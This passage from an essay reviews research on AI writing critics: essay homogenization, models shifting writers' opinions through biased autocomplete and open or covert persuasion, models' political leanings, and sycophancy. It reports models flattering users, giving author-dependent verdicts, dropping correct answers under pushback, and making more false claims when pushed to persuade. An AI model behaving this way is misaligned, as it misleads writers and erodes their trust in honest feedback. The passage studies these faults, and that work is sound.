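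Among writers who used two assistants, the average similarity of key points was 0.737, almost the same as for people writing alone (0.735) and lower than with one assistant (0.748). The evidence that two assistants led to less similarity than one is only suggestive (p = 0.065). Essay quality was 0.23 points higher with two assistants than for people writing alone. This gain was slightly smaller than with one assistant, but the difference was not significant.

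The experiment changed both the number of models and their roles, so either could explain the result. Wan and Kalman showed that varied roles can help even with a single model. They had GPT-4o generate story plots as ten different characters, each with its own cultural background, interests and way of thinking. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 82.9, on a scale where identical plots would score 100, compared with 87.4 for plots by the same character. Plots from one plain prompt run 30 times on GPT-4 scored 91.0. The stories people then wrote using the characters' plots were at least as diverse as those written by people who had no AI.

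In that experiment, different writers could receive ideas from different characters. The essay writers with two assistants all had the same pair of assistant roles, so differences in roles between writers can't explain why their essays stayed diverse. The essays may have stayed diverse because the writers had more comments to choose from, or because they found the comments too much to deal with and kept more of their own ideas.

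The second explanation has some support. Writers with two assistants were the most likely to report feeling overwhelmed or confused, and they found the support less helpful than writers with one assistant did. One said that the suggestions from both models were distracting and made the direction of the essay less clear. Another complained that ChatGPT kept raising counterarguments, which was the role the researchers had given it. A writer could reduce this burden by finishing her draft first and then consulting the models one at a time, but the experiment didn't test this.

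### Rewarding originality

Another remedy is to reward writers for originality. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories and 400 write pitches for a digital camera. Half the people in each experiment had access to GPT-5 mini. The researchers also varied the reward. Some competed for a limited number of bonuses for the most original work, while others could earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality.

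Among people who used AI to write pitches, those rewarded for originality produced more varied texts on six of seven embedding measures. The differences for stories were mostly in the same direction but were not statistically significant, perhaps because that experiment was smaller. In both experiments, AI users rewarded for originality still produced less varied work than people writing alone.

Most participants used the AI to rewrite text. In the story experiment, 91% asked for at least one complete draft, and only 14% of requests were for opinions or creative advice. The first drafts were very similar, and several began with the narrator waking up. People then made them more varied by editing them and asking for changes. The reward for originality seems to have worked mainly by making people use less of the AI's text. In the typical pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the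 AI under this reward, compared with 87% under a reward for quality. AI critique already leaves all the wording to the writer, so such a reward has less to change. It could still encourage writers to reject suggestions they expect everyone else to receive.

People with more experience of AI, by contrast, tended to use more of its text, and their work was more alike. They may have trusted it more or been quicker to get what they wanted from it. Either way, they didn't seem to have learned how to use it without losing variety.

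Rewarding originality also somewhat lowered the technical quality of the writing. Jo and Raghavan found that this did not explain the gain in variety, which remained when they compared texts of similar quality. However, the two rewards differed in more than originality, because only one made people compete, which may have encouraged a different kind of effort.

Favoring novelty has a further drawback for arguments that it doesn't have for stories. A newspaper that gave priority to letters with a reason nobody else had offered might print a false claim as readily as a true but neglected one.

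## Whether AI critique shifts writers' opinions

A writer's text and her opinion can each change without the other. The experiments on homogenization compared what people wrote, so they don't show whether those who wrote more typical essays also came to hold more typical views. To detect an opinion shift, researchers have to ask writers separately what they believe about the issue.

Suppose an AI critic tells the bus fare writer that abolishing fares is too drastic. She might change her text to ask for half-price fares because she expects the editor to prefer that, but still want free buses. Or the comment might prompt her to recheck the town's budget, find that free buses would cost more than the library service, and change her mind for a good reason. Or she might learn nothing new, but after reading "too drastic" in three rounds of comments and rewriting the piece accordingly, find that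 half-price fares now seem more sensible to her. I will call this kind of change in belief, made without a good reason, an unreasoned shift.

### When the text moves

Writers often approve text that expresses a stronger view than their own words did. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. A model then wrote a version from each writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when reading the AI-assisted versions than when reading the writers' own paragraphs.

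Writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time, although most disliked the idea of AI making their political stance seem more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, warning writers that AI tends to do this did not reliably change either figure. These results differ from the rise in neutral essays among heavy AI users, perhaps because the models here had to argue for a stance the writer had already given them.

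In about half of the cases where writers in Röttger and colleagues' study preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Some may have held a stronger view than they had managed to express, and others may have adopted the model's view. The researchers didn't ask the writers for their opinions again afterwards, so it's unclear how many did each. AI critique should lead fewer writers to adopt the model's view, since they do the rewording themselves.

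### A test for unreasoned shifts

We can test a critique that changes a writer's belief by asking whether a critic leaning the other way would have moved the writer just as far toward the opposite view. The library comparison passes because a critic that favoured free buses could not have found a true figure showing that they cost nothing. The comment "too drastic" fails if "too timid" would have moved her just as far.

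Researchers can run the test only on groups, because a single writer can't come fresh to both critics. They randomly give some people an AI that leans one way and others an AI that leans the other. Suppose people move by *a* toward the first AI's side and by *b* toward the second's. The average, (a + b) ÷ 2, is the movement that follows the AI's lean. Half the difference, (a − b) ÷ 2, is one side's advantage over the other, which may come from better reasons.

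*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) used this design with autocomplete that argued either for or against social media. Opinions moved toward the AI's side by 0.22 standard deviations when it argued for social media and by 0.19 when it argued against. The AI's position therefore accounted for a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations, and less than 0.02 favored one side regardless of what the AI argued.

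Even careful writers can fail the test. Contested questions have good arguments on both sides, and someone who hears only one side's arguments may reasonably move toward it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they saw. The bus fare writer could likewise check every objection, find them all sound, and still end up with a lopsided view because the critic had raised only costs.

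### Biased autocomplete

The most thorough evidence that AI can shift beliefs during writing comes from two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026).

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. Some wrote alone. Others saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete.

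In a survey afterwards, people who had used autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who had written alone. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading a list of the arguments had a weaker effect than autocomplete, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift.

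In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Opinions again moved toward the AI's position among people who wrote with the suggestions, but not among those who wrote without them.

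According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift in their opinions.

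The study used an assistant with a deliberately strong bias and measured only short-term effects. It also did not establish why opinions moved. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had written, or inferred their views from it. The suggestions may instead have made one side's arguments easier to recall. If people's views follow what they write, an AI critic would shift beliefs mainly when a writer revises toward its position. If the arguments become easier to recall, reading the critic's comments could be enough. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits the recall explanation, but they could also have put the AI's ideas into their own words.

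### From autocomplete to critique

Autocomplete continues the writer's own sentence, so its claims aren't presented as someone else's. In one example from the experiments, a participant typed "In my view," and the AI finished the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal. A comment such as "you have no evidence that traffic would fall" plainly comes from a critic, and the work of Trouche and colleagues suggests that people are stricter with arguments they attribute to others. Critique also arrives after the writer has worked out a position. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

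On the other hand, a critic judges the draft, and people readily credit AI with expertise. Even when the assistant in the social media experiment contradicted people's views, only 15% said that it lacked knowledge or expertise. A critic may earn more trust by being right. After it catches the false figure about collection costs, the bus fare writer might defer to its opinion that parking charges are unfair, even though she can't check that opinion against a budget as she could the figure.

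AI models also use persuasive techniques without being told to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations in which users asked for information or advice. All but three of 7,657 AI replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which hardly counts as manipulation, and the simulation couldn't show whether the replies would have changed anyone's mind. But the finding makes it harder to distinguish a model that persuades from one that only comments.

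### When AI argues openly

Experiments on dialogue resemble critique more closely, because the AI states its case and people can reply. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that conversations with a model can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such dialogues.

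Many of these people probably changed their minds for good reasons. But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites later research, including work by Costello and colleagues, as evidence that models can also promote conspiracy beliefs. If a model can argue people into a false belief as well as out of one, a change of mind after talking to it isn't good evidence that the model was right.

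*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined how persuasiveness relates to accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In a follow-up a month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

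In an average condition, the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points out of 100, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. The second figure is more relevant to a writer who asks for objections, because the critic is then arguing against her view.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Of eight strategies the researchers tried, telling the model to present facts and evidence was the most effective, beating storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

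The conditions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 factual claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

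The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model told to supply many facts runs out of good ones, while the person talking to it is impressed by how many there are. A long list of objections could affect a writer the same way. She may lose confidence in her main argument because the critic made 12 points against it, even if a third of them would turn out to be wrong when she checked them.

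### Resistance

Warnings reduce AI's influence more when it argues openly than when it autocompletes text, though they don't make people more discerning. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a belief that most economists reject, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version included a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

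People who got no warning moved an average of 1.20 points toward the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who got the strongest warning moved 0.86 points, or 28% less. They also wrote and argued more. Autocomplete gives people no comparable chance to argue. That may be why warnings failed in the autocomplete study, although the two studies' warnings also differed in content.

The people who resisted were rejecting arguments that most economists accept. Their suspicion of the source protected them from the AI's influence whether or not its arguments were good. A writer who dismisses a critic as politically biased may avoid changing her opinion without good reason, but she may also publish a mistake that the critic correctly identified.

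People with firm views may be harder to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political stance. An analysis of the conversations suggested that people with moderate views were more easily convinced, while those with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched. The averages from these experiments may therefore overstate how much AI critique would change the opinions of columnists with strong views.

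### Asking for the argument

Most dialogue experiments pay people to discuss a subject the researchers chose. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally into the conversation.

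Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Only 60% of the group saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added an economics news story and conversation starters to the site to help the topic come up. Even if the whole effect came from those people, their opinions moved by less than 0.06 standard deviations on average. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

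Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion. It changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the covert persuasion.

Velez and colleagues conclude that most dialogue experiments exaggerate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force people into a political argument. This doesn't apply to AI critique, because a writer who pastes in a column and asks for the strongest objections has started the argument herself. Every political draft she submits is a chance for the AI to influence her views, and the covert chatbot rarely had that chance.

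Open argument also moved people who had supported basic income 0.42 standard deviations against it, and people who had opposed it 0.22 standard deviations toward it. This is only a rough version of the reversal test because the two groups contained different people, but it suggests that much of the movement depended on which side the AI took.

A typical critic should move writers less than this. The AI in the experiment had instructions to persuade, whereas a critic may raise objections and then help the writer answer them. The experiment was also about basic income, on which the researchers expected few people to have settled views. None of these experiments measured writers' opinions before and after a critique of their own drafts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

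### From individual shifts to public opinion

Individual shifts add up to a shift in public opinion when they go the same way. Suppose each writer's view of free buses is a number from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour), and a critic moves everyone a fraction *k* of the way toward its own position, *c*. The average view then moves by

k × (c − the old average)

and the gap between any two writers shrinks by the fraction k. If k is 0.05, c is 70 and the old average is 50, the average rises to 51, and two writers who were 40 points apart end up 38 points apart. No individual would notice a change this small, but it would affect everyone who used the critic.

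A critic that has no position of its own and objects to every draft would make supporters of free buses less keen and opponents less hostile. If the two sides were equally large and equally easy to move, the average would stay at 50 while views converged. A critic that confirmed each writer's existing view would push the two sides apart.

The average opinion therefore moves most when many people use one model, or several models that lean the same way. The effects of models that lean in different directions partly cancel out. Even a small shift can matter in a close election, and Naaman notes that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the result. But far fewer people write opinion pieces than vote, so a shift among writers would affect the public mainly through what they publish.

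### Which way the models lean

Most tests place leading models somewhat left of centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, averaged −7.81, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes a 2025 evaluation by Promptfoo in which every leading model scored left of centre on 2,500 political statements, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

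The same paper objects that such research relies on abstract tests designed for people, while actual users give models practical tasks. A Swedish study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), comes closer to ordinary use. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, the researchers asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.3, to write texts such as essays and short blog posts. The study covered 107 political issues with 77 kinds of task and produced about 148,000 texts, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

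The texts favoured no single party and mostly fell near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's differed markedly from the others on migration, crime and gender. These findings don't necessarily contradict the American results, because the middle of Swedish politics may well be left of centre by American standards, and a model that shows a political lean in a role-play may still write a balanced essay.

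Neither kind of test measures bias in a model's critiques. A model could write balanced essays about bus fares and still object more harshly to drafts that favour abolishing fares than to drafts that favour keeping them. Researchers could check for this bias by giving the model pairs of equally well-argued drafts on opposite sides and comparing the number and severity of its objections.

Developers have some control over these leanings, but it isn't clear how much they have changed them. According to Chalmers, most companies seem to aim for fairly neutral and inoffensive texts, while Musk has said that he wants Grok to be closer to his own views. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some tests place Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. American developers also face political pressure from a July 2025 executive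 order that targeted "woke AI" in the federal government. We can't measure the effect of that pressure by comparing older and newer scores, because the tests used different models, questions and scales.

A developer can also change a model's behaviour for many users at once. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was hard to miss, but users would be much less likely to notice if an AI critic began objecting slightly more often to drafts on one side of an issue.

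## Critics that agree too easily

A critic with no political lean can still mislead writers by agreeing with each of them. A chatbot might tell the bus fare writer that her case for free buses is compelling, then tell her neighbour the same about his case for keeping fares, and neither would learn whether their drafts are any good.

### Flattery, politeness and justified agreement

Feedback on a draft is sycophantic when the verdict depends on what the writer hopes to hear instead of what the draft contains. A critic isn't sycophantic if it softens an objection but still makes it, or if it starts with the strengths or saves small faults for a later draft without hiding a serious problem. Praising a good argument isn't sycophantic either, because the praise is accurate. A model is sycophantic, even without using flattering words, if it would question the figure on collection costs in anyone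 else's draft but passes over it in the bus fare writer's.

A critic can also flatter by what it leaves out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that when someone states an opinion and asks what to do, a model that only offers suggestions may implicitly endorse the opinion. A critic that comments only on commas and paragraph breaks likewise implies that the argument is sound.

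People notice some kinds of sycophancy more readily than others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate chatbots in conversations about personal and moral problems. The ratings separated into three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. People tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited and badly of obsequious ones, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. A writer may therefore distrust gushing praise but not notice a missing objection, even though the missing objection does more harm to what she publishes.

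A critic can change its verdict without being sycophantic. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) try to separate sycophantic shifts from the rational changes that new evidence justifies. The critic should reconsider if the bus fare writer answers an objection with the town's accounts, but not if she only says she is sure.

### One draft, three owners

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word "sycophancy" traditionally implies insincerity for personal gain. It is hard to know whether a model is insincere, but anyone can test whether its verdict on a draft depends on who wrote it. The tester submits the same draft in three separate conversations and changes only the sentence that names its author: the user, a stranger, or someone the user opposes. The request must stay the same, because asking for feedback on one's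 own draft and for the flaws in an opponent's would be two different tasks. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so each version needs many runs. Any consistent difference between versions must then come from the stated author.

These are invented average scores, out of 10, that three critics might give the bus fare draft:

| Critic | User's own | Stranger's | Opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
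| A | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| B | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| C | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Critic A is sycophantic, because its scores differ by three points for reasons unrelated to the text. Critic B is generous to everyone, so it may be a poor judge, but it doesn't favour the user. Critic C favours the user by as much as critic A does, though it looks rigorous because it gives her only 5. The test should also compare the critics' objections, because a critic might give all three versions a 7 but mention the false figure only when the draft is an opponent's.

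Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early version of this test on five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, then asked again with an added sentence such as "I wrote the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". GPT-4 judged whether the comments had become more positive. The assistants were more positive when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when users said they disliked it.

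Newer models still do this. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Leaving out ties, the comments should become more positive about 50% of the time if the added sentence makes no difference. They became more positive 79.5% of the time after "I wrote" and 45.6% after "I did not write". The figure was 94.7% when the user said "I really like" the text and 2.2% for "I really dislike". So the model responded more consistently to the user's opinion of a text than to who had written it. These percentages measure how often the comments changed, not by how much, and another model judged the changes.

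In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's safety testing, Anthropic says the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 on the company's own tests. "Wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, became slightly more common. A writer needs a critic that avoids both faults, and a sycophancy score measures only one. The card's results can't be compared with Naveed and Fain's because the tests differ.

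### How training rewards agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. If people choose agreeable replies slightly more often than the replies' other merits justify, a scoring model trained on those choices will score agreement higher, and a language model trained to get high scores will agree more.

Sharma and colleagues found evidence that people favour replies that agree with the user. They used 15,000 pairs of replies that people had already compared. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

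Even a small advantage for agreement can matter. Suppose agreement raises a reply's chance of being chosen from 50% to 56%. In the formula that developers use to turn choices into scores, that advantage is worth ln(0.56 ÷ 0.44), or about 0.24 points. An honest objection then outscores agreement only if its other merits add more than 0.24 points, which is less likely for a minor or uncertain objection than for a serious, well-explained one.

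When a user stated a misconception, the scoring model behind Claude 2 scored a convincing reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time. People asked to compare such replies also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though the misconceptions were attributed to someone else.

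The evidence that training on such scores makes models more sycophantic is more mixed. Claude 2 gave more sycophantic feedback as Anthropic trained it against the scoring model, but it was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, and some other forms of sycophancy did not increase. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. That further training includes learning from example conversations as well as from people's ratings, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

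### When the writer argues back

Writers often dispute criticism, and a critic that gives way too easily is of little use to them. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions from five collections. They picked questions on which two models disagreed, then showed one model's answer to the other model as if it were a user's objection. The original answer was right in about half of the cases, and the objection was right in the rest.

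Models switched answers more often when the user confidently asserted an answer than when the user gave reasons for it. When the user said only "The answer should be C", models switched 84.5% of the time on average. When the user gave full reasoning and formally asked the model to assess it, they switched 56.1% of the time. When the formal request included an answer but no reasoning, they switched 24.1% of the time. Both formal versions also reminded the model to consider its earlier analysis, which may explain some of the difference.

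Models did better when they saw both answers side by side and had to choose the more accurate one. Going by the averages, if a model began with 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, the user's bare assertion would lead it to correct 93 of the wrong answers and abandon 76 of the right ones, a net gain of 17. With the side-by-side comparison, it would correct 56 and abandon 31, a net gain of 25.

So a writer proves very little by winning an argument with an AI critic. If the bus fare writer types "the traffic point is fine" and the model agrees, she has mainly learned how it responds to being contradicted. She also cannot assume that the model drops only its weakest objections. Yao and colleagues found that when a user's objection named an alternative answer, most models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Citing a source may not make the model's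 agreement more reliable either. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study in which rebuttals with citations were the most likely to move models to a wrong answer.

Kim and Khashabi suggest starting a new session and presenting the disagreement as something to evaluate. The writer could paste in the objection and her reply, without saying which is hers, and ask which is better supported. They tested this only on questions with a correct answer, so it should help more with checking the figure on collection costs than with deciding whether parking charges are fair.

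### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In it, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that affirmed their views, some with a version that questioned them, and some with the ordinary model. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

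According to Iyer, the affirming chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, and the ordinary model had no significant effect on extremity. These changes are small, but they followed a single brief conversation. People saw the affirming chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

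The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested praise and information separately. Attitudes became more extreme when the chatbot gave people facts supporting their view than when it gave them facts opposing it. When chatbots gave no facts, those that affirmed people's views and those that questioned them did not differ in their effect on extremity. Praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A critic that calls the bus fare draft brilliant may therefore do less to harden the writer's view than one that offers four more facts in favour of free buses.

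One-sided evidence can also mislead people who have no political stake in the answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary model inflated their confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People who received unbiased evidence found the rule five times as often. Examples that a chatbot selects to fit a person's guess will fit whether or not the guess is right, so they can raise confidence in a wrong answer. An ordinary model did harm here but had no clear effect on attitudes to gun control, perhaps because people already knew there was another side to that debate.

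In the journal version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts and found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone asked about leaving rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable", whereas the most popular human reply was that they should have taken the rubbish home.

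The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose actions were endorsed rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger (2.04 and 1.45 points) in an experiment where people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those whose actions had been endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

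In one experiment, whether the reply had a warm or neutral tone did not significantly change its effect on people's judgement. This suggests that telling a critic to drop the compliments would achieve little if its verdict stayed the same. However, none of the experiments had a neutral comparison group, so some of the differences may come from disapproval making people humbler. A quarrel with a friend also differs from a newspaper column, though both require people to consider someone else's point of view, which the sycophantic replies mentioned less often.

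People rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, even though the replies misled them. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more willing to use the model again.

Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern in policy debates. They had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and one instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the models on factual questions, the accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% correct answers, the ordinary model with 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. All four did about equally well on a knowledge test without pressure, so differences in knowledge don't explain the gap.

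Participants nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. Making the ordinary model more sycophantic did not improve its ratings, perhaps because it was already agreeable enough. Opinions changed in about 37% of discussions whichever version people used, but confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary model. The accuracy-first version may also have been less warm, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

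### Opposite effects on diversity

Flattery and shared opinions affect diversity in opposite ways. Suppose two writers rate free buses at 30 and 70 out of 100. An opinionated critic that moves everyone 5% of the way toward its own position shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 38, as in the earlier example. A sycophantic critic that moves each writer 5% further from the midpoint leaves them at 29 and 71. The gap grows to 42, but neither writer has had to answer a good objection.

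A community of writers with sycophantic critics could therefore have a wide range of stances and many bad arguments, so diversity of stance is not evidence that the critics are working well. Making a critic less sycophantic could reduce that diversity if the critic has a political lean, because it may start pushing writers it would previously have flattered toward its own views.

The same model can have both effects, because it can praise a draft's main argument while suggesting changes to the supporting reasons. It might tell the bus fare writer and her neighbour that their main arguments are persuasive, then advise both to mention low-income passengers, cite a study and explain the cost to the town. The two would still disagree, perhaps more firmly, but their supporting reasons would become more alike.

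Critics that agree too easily may push people's stances apart while making their reasons more alike, and there is some evidence for each effect. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary model sided with both parties in 24.6% of 1,591 personal conflicts when it heard each party's account separately, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 62.7%. Kim, Chang and colleagues found that essays written by models on opposite sides of a debate shared about twice as many reasons as essays written by people. But nobody has measured both effects in drafts that people revised after AI critique. Researchers would need to score stances and reasons separately, because in a single diversity score, greater distance between stances might offset greater similarity between reasons.

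### Asking for harsh criticism

Many writers try to avoid flattery by telling the model to be brutal. The closest test of this is Naveed and Fain's second experiment, although their accuracy-first version was told to be candid rather than harsh. They asked 198 people to write two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. People drafted each email alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions, and revised it themselves. The model was told not to write or rewrite the emails, so this was AI critique.

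Candid feedback led people to add more text, but the emails were not detectably better. People added an average of 14.7 words after feedback from the accuracy-first version and 8.9 after feedback from the ordinary model. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the final emails differed by only 0.03 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18), so a large benefit is unlikely for this task. But a complaint about headphones gives people little chance to make a mistaken argument, and the model that graded the emails used a scale designed for an English language test. A candid critic might help more with a column that relies on a false figure.

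The instruction to be candid made the feedback fairer. With the accuracy-first version, comments became more positive 64.4% of the time after "I wrote" and 48.0% after "I did not write", a gap of about 16 points, compared with 34 for the ordinary model. It is therefore worth asking a model to judge a draft on its merits, even if this doesn't remove the bias completely.

Asking for brutal criticism is riskier because it reveals which verdict the writer wants. A model that tends to give users what they ask for may exaggerate small faults or invent new ones. Pretending that an opponent wrote the draft could have the same effect, since saying "I really dislike" a text almost always made the comments more negative, regardless of the text's quality. A harsher review might identify a real flaw that a gentler one left out, but none of these studies checked whether the additional objections were correct.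 Withholding the author's name and any hint of what the writer thinks of the draft removes the pressure to praise it without adding pressure to criticize it.

A writer can test whether a harsh critic is more discerning than an ordinary one by giving both a draft she has checked carefully and a copy with a false figure added. If the harsh critic finds the false figure more often and raises few objections to the checked draft, its objections are better. If it makes ten serious objections to each version, it is only producing more objections.

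## Errors that every user of the same critic shares

A critic can be candid and politically neutral and still regularly miss a certain kind of flaw. When many writers use that critic, it misses the flaw in all their drafts. Suppose people in two hundred towns write about free buses, and the critic they all use never checks whether the buses have room for more passengers. Each writer may get sound comments on her figures and tone. But wherever the buses are already full, the published piece will leave out that problem, and readers won't find it in other towns' papers either.

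### Fewer errors, but all of one kind

In a hypothetical set of 100 drafts, each draft has one flaw. There are ten kinds of flaw, and each kind appears in ten drafts. Three people read every draft independently, and each has a 40% chance of catching any flaw. The chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, so about 22 of the 100 flaws remain, roughly two of each kind.

Now suppose an AI critic reads the drafts instead. It always catches nine kinds of flaw and never catches the tenth. Only ten flaws reach print, but they are all of the same kind, and every draft that had this flaw still has it.

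| Who reads the drafts | Surviving flaws | Of each of the first nine kinds | Of the tenth kind |
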